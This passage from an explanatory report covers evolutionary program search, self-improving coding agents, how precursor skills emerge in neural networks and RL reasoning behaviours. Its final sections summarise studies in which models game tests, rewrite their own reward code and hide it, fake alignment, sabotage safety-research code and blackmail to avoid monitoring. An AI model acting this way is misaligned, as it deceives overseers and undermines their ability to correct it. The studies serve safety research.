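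The benefit of searching in several directions depends on the problem. In *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026), starting the search in one direction instead of several lowered the average score by 7.7 per cent on a signal-filtering task but made little difference to circle packing. Each average came from only three runs. Better information can also matter more than diversity. *AdaEvolve* (2026) removed features from its system one at a time, and results were worst when the model no longer received new written suggestions after progress stalled. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), letting the system look up published research improved the best scores on both tasks tested.

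Gideoni and colleagues effectively tested what happens without any intermediate programs. In their simplest method, the language model writes every program from the same instructions, so no program has an ancestor, and the experimenters keep the best one. In a second method, the model also sees a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. The researchers compared both methods with ShinkaEvolve on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve work, spending $20 per method on each problem.

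Writing every program from scratch, without any stepping stones, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve's elaborate evolutionary search on four of the nine problems. Showing the model earlier programs did so on six. Compared with writing from scratch, showing earlier programs did better on four problems, worse on two and the same on three, so it gave at most a modest advantage overall. These counts could easily change with more runs, since ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem.

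The hints and problem formulations that people supplied at the start made a bigger difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for circle packing include expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges. It reached its best published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, every method improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, every method they ran reached 0.3482. People may therefore be taking some of the hardest steps in these searches before the search begins.

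### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A *coding agent* is a language model combined with a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Because that program is also code, an agent can edit its own code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used this ability to evolve coding agents. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. They kept the language model fixed and evolved only the code around it.

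The system repeats these steps:

1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first contains one simple agent.
2. Have a second language model read the record of a task that the parent failed and propose one general improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. Test the resulting child on programming tasks.
5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

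The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix real bugs reported in open-source Python projects. Running all 500 for every child would have cost too much, so each child first attempted 10 tasks and, if it could still edit code, another 50. It attempted a further 140 only if it had solved more than 40 per cent of the first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

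Unlike MAP-Elites, the system never discards a working agent, so selection takes place only when it chooses a parent. An agent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and already has *n* working children gets the weight

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth. Once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's 0.047. Low-scoring agents can therefore become parents, but usually only after the system has tried the better ones several times.

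After 80 iterations, each producing one new agent, the best score had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. The original agent could only view or replace whole files. Its descendants could view selected lines and replace short passages. They also made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, and compared it with three altered versions.

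| Version | SWE-bench tasks solved | Polyglot tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Greedy: the highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-improvement: the original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but this is weak evidence on whether lower-scoring steps are useful, because that version accepted every working child, however bad, and could never return to an earlier one. Only about a third of its children could still edit code, compared with about half in the full system.

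The greedy version is a closer equivalent of Covert's ban on harmful mutations. A child that scores below its parent can't become a parent, so no lineage can pass through a drop in score. The greedy version reached about 40 per cent, ten points below the full system. But it also concentrated all its attempts on a single agent at a time. The full system might have scored higher because it spread its attempts across more of the good agents, even if none of its low-scoring agents contributed anything.

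Covert ran 50 populations under each rule, whereas Zhang and colleagues report one SWE-bench run of the full system, which cost about $22,000, and no repeats of any altered version. If the scores of the full and greedy versions each come from 200 tasks, the difference between them is about twice its standard error, which reflects chance variation in the test results but leaves out variation between runs. The Polyglot results are slightly stronger evidence, because three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. The single greedy score of 30.0 per cent is well below that, though how much greedy runs vary is unknown.

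### Two dips in the winning lineage

Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Zhang and colleagues present these dips as evidence that the archive let the system explore past a temporary loss and find something better. A harmful stepping stone would produce this pattern, but the pattern has at least two other explanations.

The lower-scoring agents may have been no worse than their parents. A score near 50 per cent on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. Comparing parent and child on the same tasks removes some of the uncertainty, but a language model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a child is exactly as good as its parent and ten tasks happen to come out differently, the child will score lower 38 per cent of the time, and a gap of 5 points would not be unusual.

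Parent choice makes such dips more likely. The system favours agents with high measured scores, and some of those agents were lucky. Their children will tend to score lower, even if the edit changed nothing important, because they inherit only the code. Gideoni and colleagues found a related effect when they evolved agents to solve competition mathematics problems. Scores fell when they tested the selected agents ten times instead of three, and all the automated searches had chosen agents that did worse than a simple majority vote over several answers.

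The other explanation is that the edits really were harmful but later success did not depend on them, because of hitchhiking or compensation. Zhang and colleagues did not reverse the edits at either dip to test whether the final agent needed them, or restart the search from the parents of those lower-scoring agents. The winning lineage passed through lower-scoring agents, but these results do not establish that it had to.

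A similar problem affects Zhang and colleagues' claim that agent 24 is a key innovation, which they base on how many later agents descend from it. Some early agent in a growing family tree will usually have many descendants, and this rule for choosing parents gives an advantage to early agents that score well. We therefore can't use the number of descendants to separate the value of agent 24's new code from the advantage of having scored well early.

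A replay test could separate them by restarting the search many times from agent 24 and from its parent. Twenty full-length runs from each would cost about $880,000 at the original price, although shorter runs might be enough. A removal test would be much cheaper, since running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. The archive preserves every edit, so an experimenter could undo the edit from iteration 4 or 56 and retest the agents that followed, provided the later code still ran without it.

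### Joining separate branches

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent inherits code from only one parent, so a useful tool invented in one branch isn't available in another unless an agent there invents it again. Weng and colleagues argue that most of the diversity in an archive of such agents is therefore wasted. Asexual organisms have the same problem, because two beneficial mutations in different lineages compete with each other instead of combining.

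Their system chooses two parents at a time and shows each one the other's code changes and the record of a task the other failed. Each parent then produces a child by editing its own code. The system ranks potential parents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent solves differ from those solved by the four most similar agents. An agent with a score of 0.4 and a novelty of 0.25 gets 0.20, so it ranks above an agent with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.09, which gets 0.15.

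Weng and colleagues compared this with a single-parent system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine. Both systems produced 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and used the same language models for the same share of the run. The best agent from the paired system solved 71.0 per cent of its tasks, against 56.7 per cent for the single-parent system. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools as important. The best paired agent had eight of them, and the best single-parent agent had five. The four it lacked had appeared in the single-parent archive, but in branches that did not lead to that agent.

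These missing tools are the most direct evidence for the claim. They also show that an archive can keep a useful variant for a whole run without ever using it. But Weng and colleagues chose the nine tools after seeing which ones had accompanied improvements, and they did not test whether adding the missing four to the best single-parent agent raised its score. They also report that the best paired agent drew on 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for the best single-parent agent. An agent that learns from two parents naturally has more ancestors, so this count is weak evidence of how many of them mattered.

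The size of the difference in scores is uncertain too. The two scores may come from different sets of tasks, because 56.7 per cent is possible with 60 tasks (34 solved) but not with 500, and 71.0 per cent is possible with 500 tasks (355 solved) but not with 60. Weng and colleagues do not report repeating either run, although the paired system also scored higher on Polyglot, by 88.3 per cent to 68.3 per cent.

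Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, also let agents learn from other branches, but through more specific comparisons. An agent may edit itself after examining one of its own failures, as in the earlier systems. It may instead compare its attempts at two tasks, which can reveal a recurring weakness, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. No code passes between the lineages, so the failing agent has to work out what the other did differently and build that into its own code.

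They compared the system with the Huxley–Gödel Machine, an earlier system that chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Both systems started from the same agent and had the same number of tests and edits.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 68.3% | 50.8% |
| Huxley–Gödel Machine | 73.3% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 78.3% | 93.2% |
| Without comparisons between tasks | not tested | 79.7% |
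| Without comparisons between lineages | not tested | 74.6% |

On SWE-bench, the advantage over the Huxley–Gödel Machine is only three tasks out of 60. The Polyglot advantage is much larger, but removing either kind of comparison eliminated nearly all of it. If each kind helped separately, a version with only one should have kept part of the gain. Either the two work well only together or the full system had a lucky run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs they could report.

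They also simulated the three systems, and comparisons helped whenever the simulation assumed that comparisons make an edit more likely to fix a fault. Each simulated agent consists of components that are either right or wrong, and a task succeeds only if all the components it needs are right. Correcting one component may bring no immediate benefit if another is still wrong, so some steps are neutral. But a correction never makes an agent worse, so there is no sign epistasis, and the simulation can't show whether sharing information between lineages makes harmful steps less necessary.

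### Scores that depend on the language model

The Mendel Gödel Machine's starting agent scored 68.3 per cent, well above the 50.0 per cent that the Darwin Gödel Machine reached after 80 iterations. The two systems used different language models, so this gap does not mean that the earlier system evolved poor agents. A better model can considerably raise the score of the same agent code. When Zhang and colleagues moved their best SWE-bench agent from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score rose to 59.5 per cent. With o3-mini, it scored 33.0 per cent.

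The benefit of an evolved change also depends on the model, much as the benefit of a mutation can depend on its genetic background. The best Polyglot agent, which evolved with o3-mini, solved 30.7 per cent of the full benchmark with that model, compared with 14.2 per cent for the original agent. Most of this advantage disappeared with two Claude models. The evolved agent scored 33.3 per cent and the original 32.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the scores were 36.8 and 35.6 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

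Some tasks are too hard for a language model however much the code around it improves. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a fixed language model rewrote the code through which it played text-based games. Its scores rose by 15 to 39 percentage points on four moderately difficult games but did not improve on NetHack, which was too hard for it. Zhou attributes the NetHack result partly to a lack of useful feedback. If every version fails, a promising intermediate scores no better than a useless one.

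SWE-bench Verified has become a poor measure of absolute ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a different benchmark because of flawed tests and because models had seen tasks or solutions in training (contamination). OpenAI had examined the 27.6 per cent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of these, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

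Comparisons within one study remain useful when every version uses the same model and tasks, because all versions face the same faulty tests and leaked solutions. But an edit might still raise the score by helping the model recall a solution instead of working one out. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence against this for their best SWE-bench agent. It solved 28.9 per cent of Polyglot, about twice as much as the original agent, although it had not encountered Polyglot while evolving.

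## Early skills that neural networks need for later ones

The self-editing coding agents changed the code around a language model but not its weights. Gradient descent, which produced those weights, also produces abilities in a certain order, sometimes suddenly after a long period without visible progress. Experimenters can save a network at any stage of training and restart from there, so they can test whether a later skill needed an earlier one, much as Lenski and Covert did with digital organisms.

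### One network and many small steps

The *loss* is a number that measures how wrong a network's outputs are. At each step, gradient descent uses a small batch of training examples to calculate, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would reduce the loss on that batch. It then adjusts all the weights at once. Training follows a single lineage rather than a population of rival variants. There is normally no archive either, because training continues from the latest weights even when engineers save earlier copies, called *checkpoints*.

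In evolution, changes occur at random and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas gradient descent determines each change by its expected effect on the loss. A precursor that reduces the loss as soon as it appears therefore works as a stepping stone in both. Large harmful steps, such as Covert's organism giving up a faster copy loop, have no close counterpart in gradient descent, which would not produce such a change and has no second lineage on which to test it. Because each batch is a sample, a step can raise the loss on the data as a whole, but usually by very little.

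Neutral changes have a looser counterpart in *plateaus*, stretches of training in which the loss hardly moves. Suppose that an ability needs three parts with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, that its overall strength is their product, and that the loss is ½(1 − *abc*)². The push on *a* is then

(1 − *abc*) × *bc*

If all three parts start at 0.1, the push on *a* is about 0.01. If *b* and *c* were already at their final value of 1, it would be 0.9, or 90 times stronger. Each part learns slowly because the others are weak. As the parts grow from 0.1 to 0.9, they spend about 85 per cent of the time getting to 0.5. The loss has fallen by less than a quarter by then, so most of the improvement comes in the last 15 per cent of the time.

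A network on this kind of plateau is moving slowly towards the solution, unlike a population drifting among neutral variants. Measurements inside the network can sometimes detect this progress. The interaction between the parts is magnitude epistasis, because strengthening any part always helps, though only slightly at first. The interaction therefore delays the ability but doesn't prevent the network from learning it.

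### Supplying the missing parts

The three-part model simplifies one from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to find out which parts of a real circuit depend on each other. The paper studies *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights.

Most language models are *transformers*, which process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and use components called *attention heads* to move information between tokens. One simple circuit continues repeated sequences, so if "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, it predicts "B". The circuit uses two heads, and neither is much use for this without the other. A head in an early layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. A head in a later layer, the *induction head*, finds an earlier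 token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token to the output.

Singh and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to find the right label in the sequence itself. It soon learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent.

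To explain the delay, they *clamped* parts of the circuit, holding them in their finished form from the start of training while the rest learned.

| Supplied in finished form | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
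| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth, with no plateau |

The plateau disappeared or nearly disappeared only when one part was left to learn. Singh and colleagues concluded that three parts were delaying each other: the first layer, matching and copying. Earlier researchers had often assumed that copying was easy. More characters slowed matching, and more labels slowed copying.

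Clamping, the opposite of a removal test, shows how much faster an ability appears when the network is given a part from the start, but it doesn't show that the part must come first. Singh and colleagues also ran a removal test, training the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Whichever head they kept, the network eventually learned the task almost perfectly but took longer, so the additional heads sped up learning but weren't necessary for it.

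Removing heads after training would have been misleading. The strongest induction head was enough on its own for 98 per cent accuracy, but removing it from the finished network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point because the other heads compensated.

### A strategy that appears and then fades

Some early abilities later disappear. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) used a similar task but kept the label for each of 12,800 classes of character fixed throughout training, so the network could either read the label from the sequence or memorise it. In-context learning appeared first and dominated for a while, then faded as training continued. The network replaced it with a mixed strategy, which this report calls the memory strategy. It recalled a character's usual label but needed to see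 that label somewhere in the sequence.

The experiments show that the memory strategy mainly helped in-context learning, rather than the reverse, even though in-context learning appeared first. Both strategies used the same second layer. The switch between them happened in the first layer, where the attention heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

Singh and colleagues then trained new networks on sequences with random labels, which only in-context learning could solve. A network that started from scratch was stuck on a long plateau, but one given the second layer from the end of the original run learned quickly. That layer had been through a period of in-context learning, which might have shaped it, so they took second layers from another network, trained only on sequences that the memory strategy could solve and in-context learning could not.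 Only layers saved after about 10 million to 32 million sequences made in-context learning possible.

The early memory strategy therefore included a partly formed mechanism that in-context learning could use, but the strategy later became too specialised for that mechanism to be reused. Restarting whole networks from these checkpoints on the original task gave results consistent with this. In-context learning appeared temporarily in networks restarted from early checkpoints, but never in those restarted after the memory strategy had fully formed.

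The memory strategy did not need in-context learning, since it developed without it in the second network and even in a network with one layer. Someone who knew only when each strategy became dominant would get the dependence backwards, because a strategy can contribute to another long before it has much effect on the network's answers.

Singh and colleagues give three conditions for such a temporary ability: it must reduce the loss, lie close to the path towards the lasting strategy, and form faster than that strategy. They reasoned that the ability would last if it also eventually performed as well as the lasting strategy. In the original task, the two examples of a character were usually different drawings, which made them harder to match. When the drawings were identical, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer, although the original version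 of that network had not fully lost the ability when training ended.

### Suppressing a precursor

Clamping and transplanting parts is practical in small networks with artificial tasks, but in larger ones, experimenters have more often changed the loss to discourage an early skill. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), for example, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in hidden words.

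During training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model improves at BLiMP, a test of whether it rates grammatical sentences above similar ungrammatical ones. To find out whether this improvement depends on the attention pattern, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. In other runs they rewarded this attention, or penalised it only for the first 3,000 steps. They trained three networks under each rule and compared them after 100,000 steps.

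| Attention to grammatically related words | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The figures support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the attention pattern is necessary for grammatical ability. Guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed networks lost only about 30 per cent of the normal networks' advantage over guessing. The penalty was still active when training ended, so the networks may have needed the pattern either to learn grammar or only to apply it.

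The other two rows show that strengthening a useful precursor does not always help. Rewarding the pattern throughout training gave an early advantage but left the network much worse at predicting words, with no gain in grammar. Suppressing it briefly gave a slightly lower loss, though the difference was no longer significant after further training. Chen and colleagues attribute both results to competition between the pattern and another strategy, which appeared after about 6,000 steps when they suppressed the pattern. Networks did worst when the suppression ended while this strategy was emerging. When the suppression lasted longer, the usual sudden rise in grammatical attention never occurred.

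They intervened during training because removing parts of a finished network can be misleading, as it can be with a finished organism. A structure may be *vestigial*, like the human tailbone, yet so closely connected to other parts that the network fails without it.

A similar experiment on induction heads, the copying circuit, had a different outcome. Olsson and colleagues (2022) observed that these heads form at about the time language models improve at in-context learning, and proposed that they underlie a wide range of such abilities. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using models with 1 billion weights. Whenever a pair of tokens repeated an earlier pair, they left the second token out of the loss, so the model gained nothing by learning to copy it. This excluded 31.7 per cent of the training tokens from the loss.

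At the end of training, the model with copying suppressed was 66 per cent less accurate than a normally trained model at continuing repeated random sequences. The smaller amount of training signal does not explain this gap. After 5,000 steps, a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen tokens ignored scored 93.5 per cent on this test, compared with 93.7 per cent for the normal model and 13.3 per cent for the model with copying suppressed.

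Şahin and colleagues then gave both models 34 tasks that called for more than copying, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The normal model averaged 20.6 per cent and the suppressed one 19.5. In some tasks, though, the right answer often appeared among the examples, where a model could copy it. Without those cases, the suppressed model scored 22.1 per cent and the normal one 15.1, and the two models acquired the ability at similar times. The higher score doesn't prove that the suppressed model had learned the tasks better, because a tendency to copy lowers the score when every answer in the examples is wrong for the new question.

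These abilities evidently did not depend on the sudden formation of induction heads. They may still have depended on some copying, because the method reduced copying without eliminating it. One head out of 128 still became very good at finding matching tokens, compared with 12 in the normal model. The main comparison used one run of each kind, but two more pairs of runs and a model with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends. Many scores were also low in absolute terms, and harder forms of in-context learning may depend on copying in ways these tasks don't test.

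### Four reasoning behaviours

Language models usually get further training after they learn to predict text. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and gradient descent makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The model can therefore learn only from answers it already produces, which makes this training more like evolution.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) reports an experiment that applied the same reinforcement learning to two models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned 0.1. Both models started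 with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the problems and Llama about 30 per cent.

Qwen's answers became longer and more accurate from around step 30, and four behaviours seemed to separate the models:

- *Verification* means checking a result.
- *Backtracking* means abandoning an approach that isn't working.
- *Subgoal setting* means aiming for an intermediate result first.
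- *Backward chaining* means working back from the target.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama did, and more often than even a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which rarely backtracked. But the two families differ in many other ways, so this comparison could not show that the behaviours caused the gap.

Gandhi and colleagues therefore taught Llama the behaviours first, a step called *priming*. They had another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write solutions to Countdown problems using specified behaviours, and trained Llama to imitate 1,000 of them. One set contained only solutions with wrong final answers. Two control sets contained no reasoning; one left it blank, and the other filled the same space with meaningless placeholders. They also tried a broader method, training Llama on 8.3 million tokens of rewritten mathematical web pages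 that were either rich in the four behaviours or nearly free of them.

| Model and training beforehand | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Qwen, none | About 60% |
| Llama, none | About 30% |
| Llama, examples of all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Llama, the same behaviours with only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Llama, blank reasoning or placeholders | About 30–35% |
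| Llama, web pages rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Llama, web pages with few of them | Limited improvement |

The controls rule out the possibility that Llama only needed to write longer answers, and the wrong answers rule out the possibility that it learned the solutions themselves. Llama may still have learned something besides the four behaviours, since a solution with a wrong final answer can contain plenty of correct arithmetic. The web pages help address this because both sets had the same size and format, and neither consisted of Countdown solutions.

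After models were primed with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. In Qwen, verification also became less explicit. The model at first wrote remarks such as that a product was too high, but later tried one combination after another without such remarks until it found the right one. Searching its final answers for explicit checks would therefore have understated the role checking had played.

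### Why wrong answers can help

A wrong solution in Countdown receives no reward for its answer, so reinforcement learning on the final score would not have favoured it. But the way of working it demonstrated made later success possible, and in this respect it resembles a neutral intermediate step.

A simple calculation suggests why priming was useful. Suppose that a share *q* of a model's answers involve backtracking, and that these succeed with probability *s*₁ while the others succeed with probability *s*₀. If we treat backtracking as a single yes-or-no choice, reinforcement learning pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to

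*q*(1 − *q*)(*s*₁ − *s*₀)

*q*(1 − *q*) is 0.16 when one answer in five involves backtracking, but about 0.001 when one in a thousand does, so the push is 160 times weaker. If the model backtracks so clumsily at first that *s*₁ is lower than *s*₀, the push reverses and the behaviour disappears, even if a better version would have helped. Imitation raises *q* directly, whether or not the imitated answers are right, so it can establish backtracking when reward alone would not.

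The comparison with a neutral mutation has limits, because imitation training did reward the behaviours, though by a different standard from the final score, and people had chosen them expecting them to be useful. The model also did not necessarily have to get worse first. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025) found a similar effect in models that search the web to answer questions, and they report scores from before and after reinforcement learning in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*.

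The four behaviours were checking information against several sources, judging which sources to trust, adapting the search, and recovering from errors. The table shows the average percentage score of Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on three sets of questions.

| Training beforehand | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 13.9 |
| Examples with correct answers, whatever the behaviours | 12.6 | 20.0 |
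| Examples with all four behaviours, about half of them correct | 11.8 | 22.3 |
| All four behaviours, correct answers only | 11.3 | 23.6 |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 9.3 | 23.5 |

The model primed on wrong answers started 2 points below the one primed on the same behaviours with correct answers, but the two finished level after reinforcement learning. This was not a fitness valley, because the model primed on wrong answers still started above the unprimed model. But choosing the highest-scoring of the five models before reinforcement learning would have meant picking the one trained on correct answers regardless of behaviour, which finished behind all three that had learned the behaviours. Those three finished about a point apart, which is too small a difference to interpret.

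### Creating abilities or amplifying them

Gandhi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful answers. If so, the skills a model has before training limit what the training can achieve. Their experiments fit this view but do not test it directly, because Llama's failure to develop the behaviours in 250 steps doesn't show that it never would.

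Whether training creates a behaviour or amplifies an existing one also depends on the amount of training. With 256 problems per step and four answers to each, 250 steps produce about 256,000 answers. A behaviour that occurs once in a million answers would probably not appear, but in a run a hundred times longer it would appear about 26 times, and training could amplify it. It might also become more frequent because training rewarded something related. A more direct test would give the original model a very large number of attempts at the problems that the trained model solves reliably. If the original model still can't solve them, reinforcement learning has done more than make existing behaviours more frequent.

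Jin and colleagues' results suggest that reward alone can even move a model away from a useful precursor. Without priming, reinforcement learning nearly doubled Qwen's score while most of the four behaviours became rarer. Error recovery, for example, fell from 39.7 to 11.2 per cent of attempts. The model therefore improved without needing more of these behaviours, but it improved less than the primed models did. Its answers also quickly became less varied, which left fewer alternatives to reinforce.

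These experiments used models with at most about 3 billion weights, each on a narrow range of tasks. Larger models may already have the relevant behaviours, or may find other ways to improve. Gandhi and colleagues measured the behaviours of the 70-billion-weight Llama but did not train it with reinforcement learning.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the behaviours themselves, adding 0.1 to the score for each of the four that appeared in an attempt. Error recovery then appeared in 86.5 per cent of attempts, but the model answered fewer questions correctly than after ordinary reinforcement learning. It scored 7.8 per cent on GAIA, one of the three sets of questions, while the two figures they give for training on correct answers alone are 11.7 and 16.3 per cent. They suggest that the model had learned to imitate the behaviours superficially to collect the reward, which would be reward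 hacking.

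## Whether early reward hacking leads to worse behaviour

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way that the designers of the score did not intend. Jin and colleagues suspected their model of it, and their example looks fairly harmless. But according to the escalation hypothesis, training keeps a minor unwanted behaviour because it earns reward, and a more serious one then builds on it. For example, a model that learns to flatter the people who rate its answers might later learn to alter the ratings.

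If early reward hacking leads to worse behaviour, it is a rewarded intermediate step rather than a neutral or harmful one, because it raises the score as soon as it appears, even if the designers dislike it. Training therefore doesn't have to pass through lower-scoring behaviour to reach it, and will keep producing it for as long as the flaw in the score lasts. The closest precedent is the simple logic functions in Avida, which spread because they earned rewards and later supplied most of the parts for EQU.

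Ordinary training seems to encourage this step. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32 to 170 per cent in four pairs of open models. In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), hacking could begin sooner when the model made more attempts at each problem, because a rare hack had more chances to occur and earn a reward. Hacking also began earlier when the easy problems came first than under many other arrangements, possibly because honest solutions are scarce on the hard problems left for later, so hacks have less competition.

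A minor hack could lead to worse behaviour in two ways. It might make a more serious hack likely enough that the model occasionally tries it, and training then rewards that hack too. Alternatively, the weight changes that produce the minor hack might also alter the model's behaviour in other situations, without any further reward.

### From flattery to tampering

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained language models on a sequence of environments that rewarded increasingly serious gaming. The early environments rewarded flattery, such as agreeing with a user's political views. Later ones rewarded altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. In the last environment, which the researchers used for testing but not training, the model could change the code that calculated its own reward.

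The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In seven of those trials it also tried to hide the change. A model without the earlier training sequence never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials, so its true rate is unlikely to be above 3 in 100,000. The earlier training therefore made tampering dozens of times more likely, although it remained rare.

A rare behaviour can still matter if later training rewards it. A run the size of Gandhi and colleagues', with about 256,000 answers, would contain roughly 350 cases of tampering at the higher rate and at most about eight at the lower one. Reinforcement learning would therefore have many more cases to amplify at the higher rate. But this is an extrapolation, because Denison and colleagues did not include that stage of training.

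The researchers also ran a kind of removal test, retraining the model so that it no longer gamed the early environments. Tampering became less common but did not disappear, so by then it did not depend entirely on flattery. Adding training for harmless behaviour to the sequence did not prevent tampering either. Like removal tests on finished organisms, this test cannot show whether the behaviour depended on flattery when it first arose. That would require comparing models that started with flattery with models that went straight to the checklists.

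As in Avida, the designers supplied the series of rewards, and nobody knows how often ordinary training contains such a series. This uncertainty is one reason Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are cautious in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rate reward hacking "weakly plausible" as a contributor to loss of control, because rates are low and studies have not confirmed that the behaviour emerges under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence and does not estimate the risk.

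### Wider misbehaviour after gaming coding tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) used a less contrived setting. They took real coding environments that the AI company Anthropic had used in training and that a model could pass without solving the problem. They told the model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning.

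The model learned to hack, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to passing coding problems. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but the misbehaviour persisted when it acted as an agent.

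This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. The coding environments did not reward the wider misbehaviour. It came with the weight changes that made hacking more likely, as a hitchhiking mutation spreads with a beneficial one.

When MacDiarmid and colleagues prevented the model from hacking, the wider misbehaviour did not develop. They also left the hacks in place and told the model during training that using them was acceptable, a method called *inoculation prompting*. The model still hacked in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

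In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so an honest solution would normally fail, and they described the available hacks in the instructions. To measure wider misbehaviour, they averaged ten scores. Eight came from conversations in which another language model probed for problems such as deception. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being monitored, or frame a colleague to gain more influence.

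| Training | Hacking at the end | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model could game | Nearly always | Raised (0.25 to 0.36 in individual runs) |
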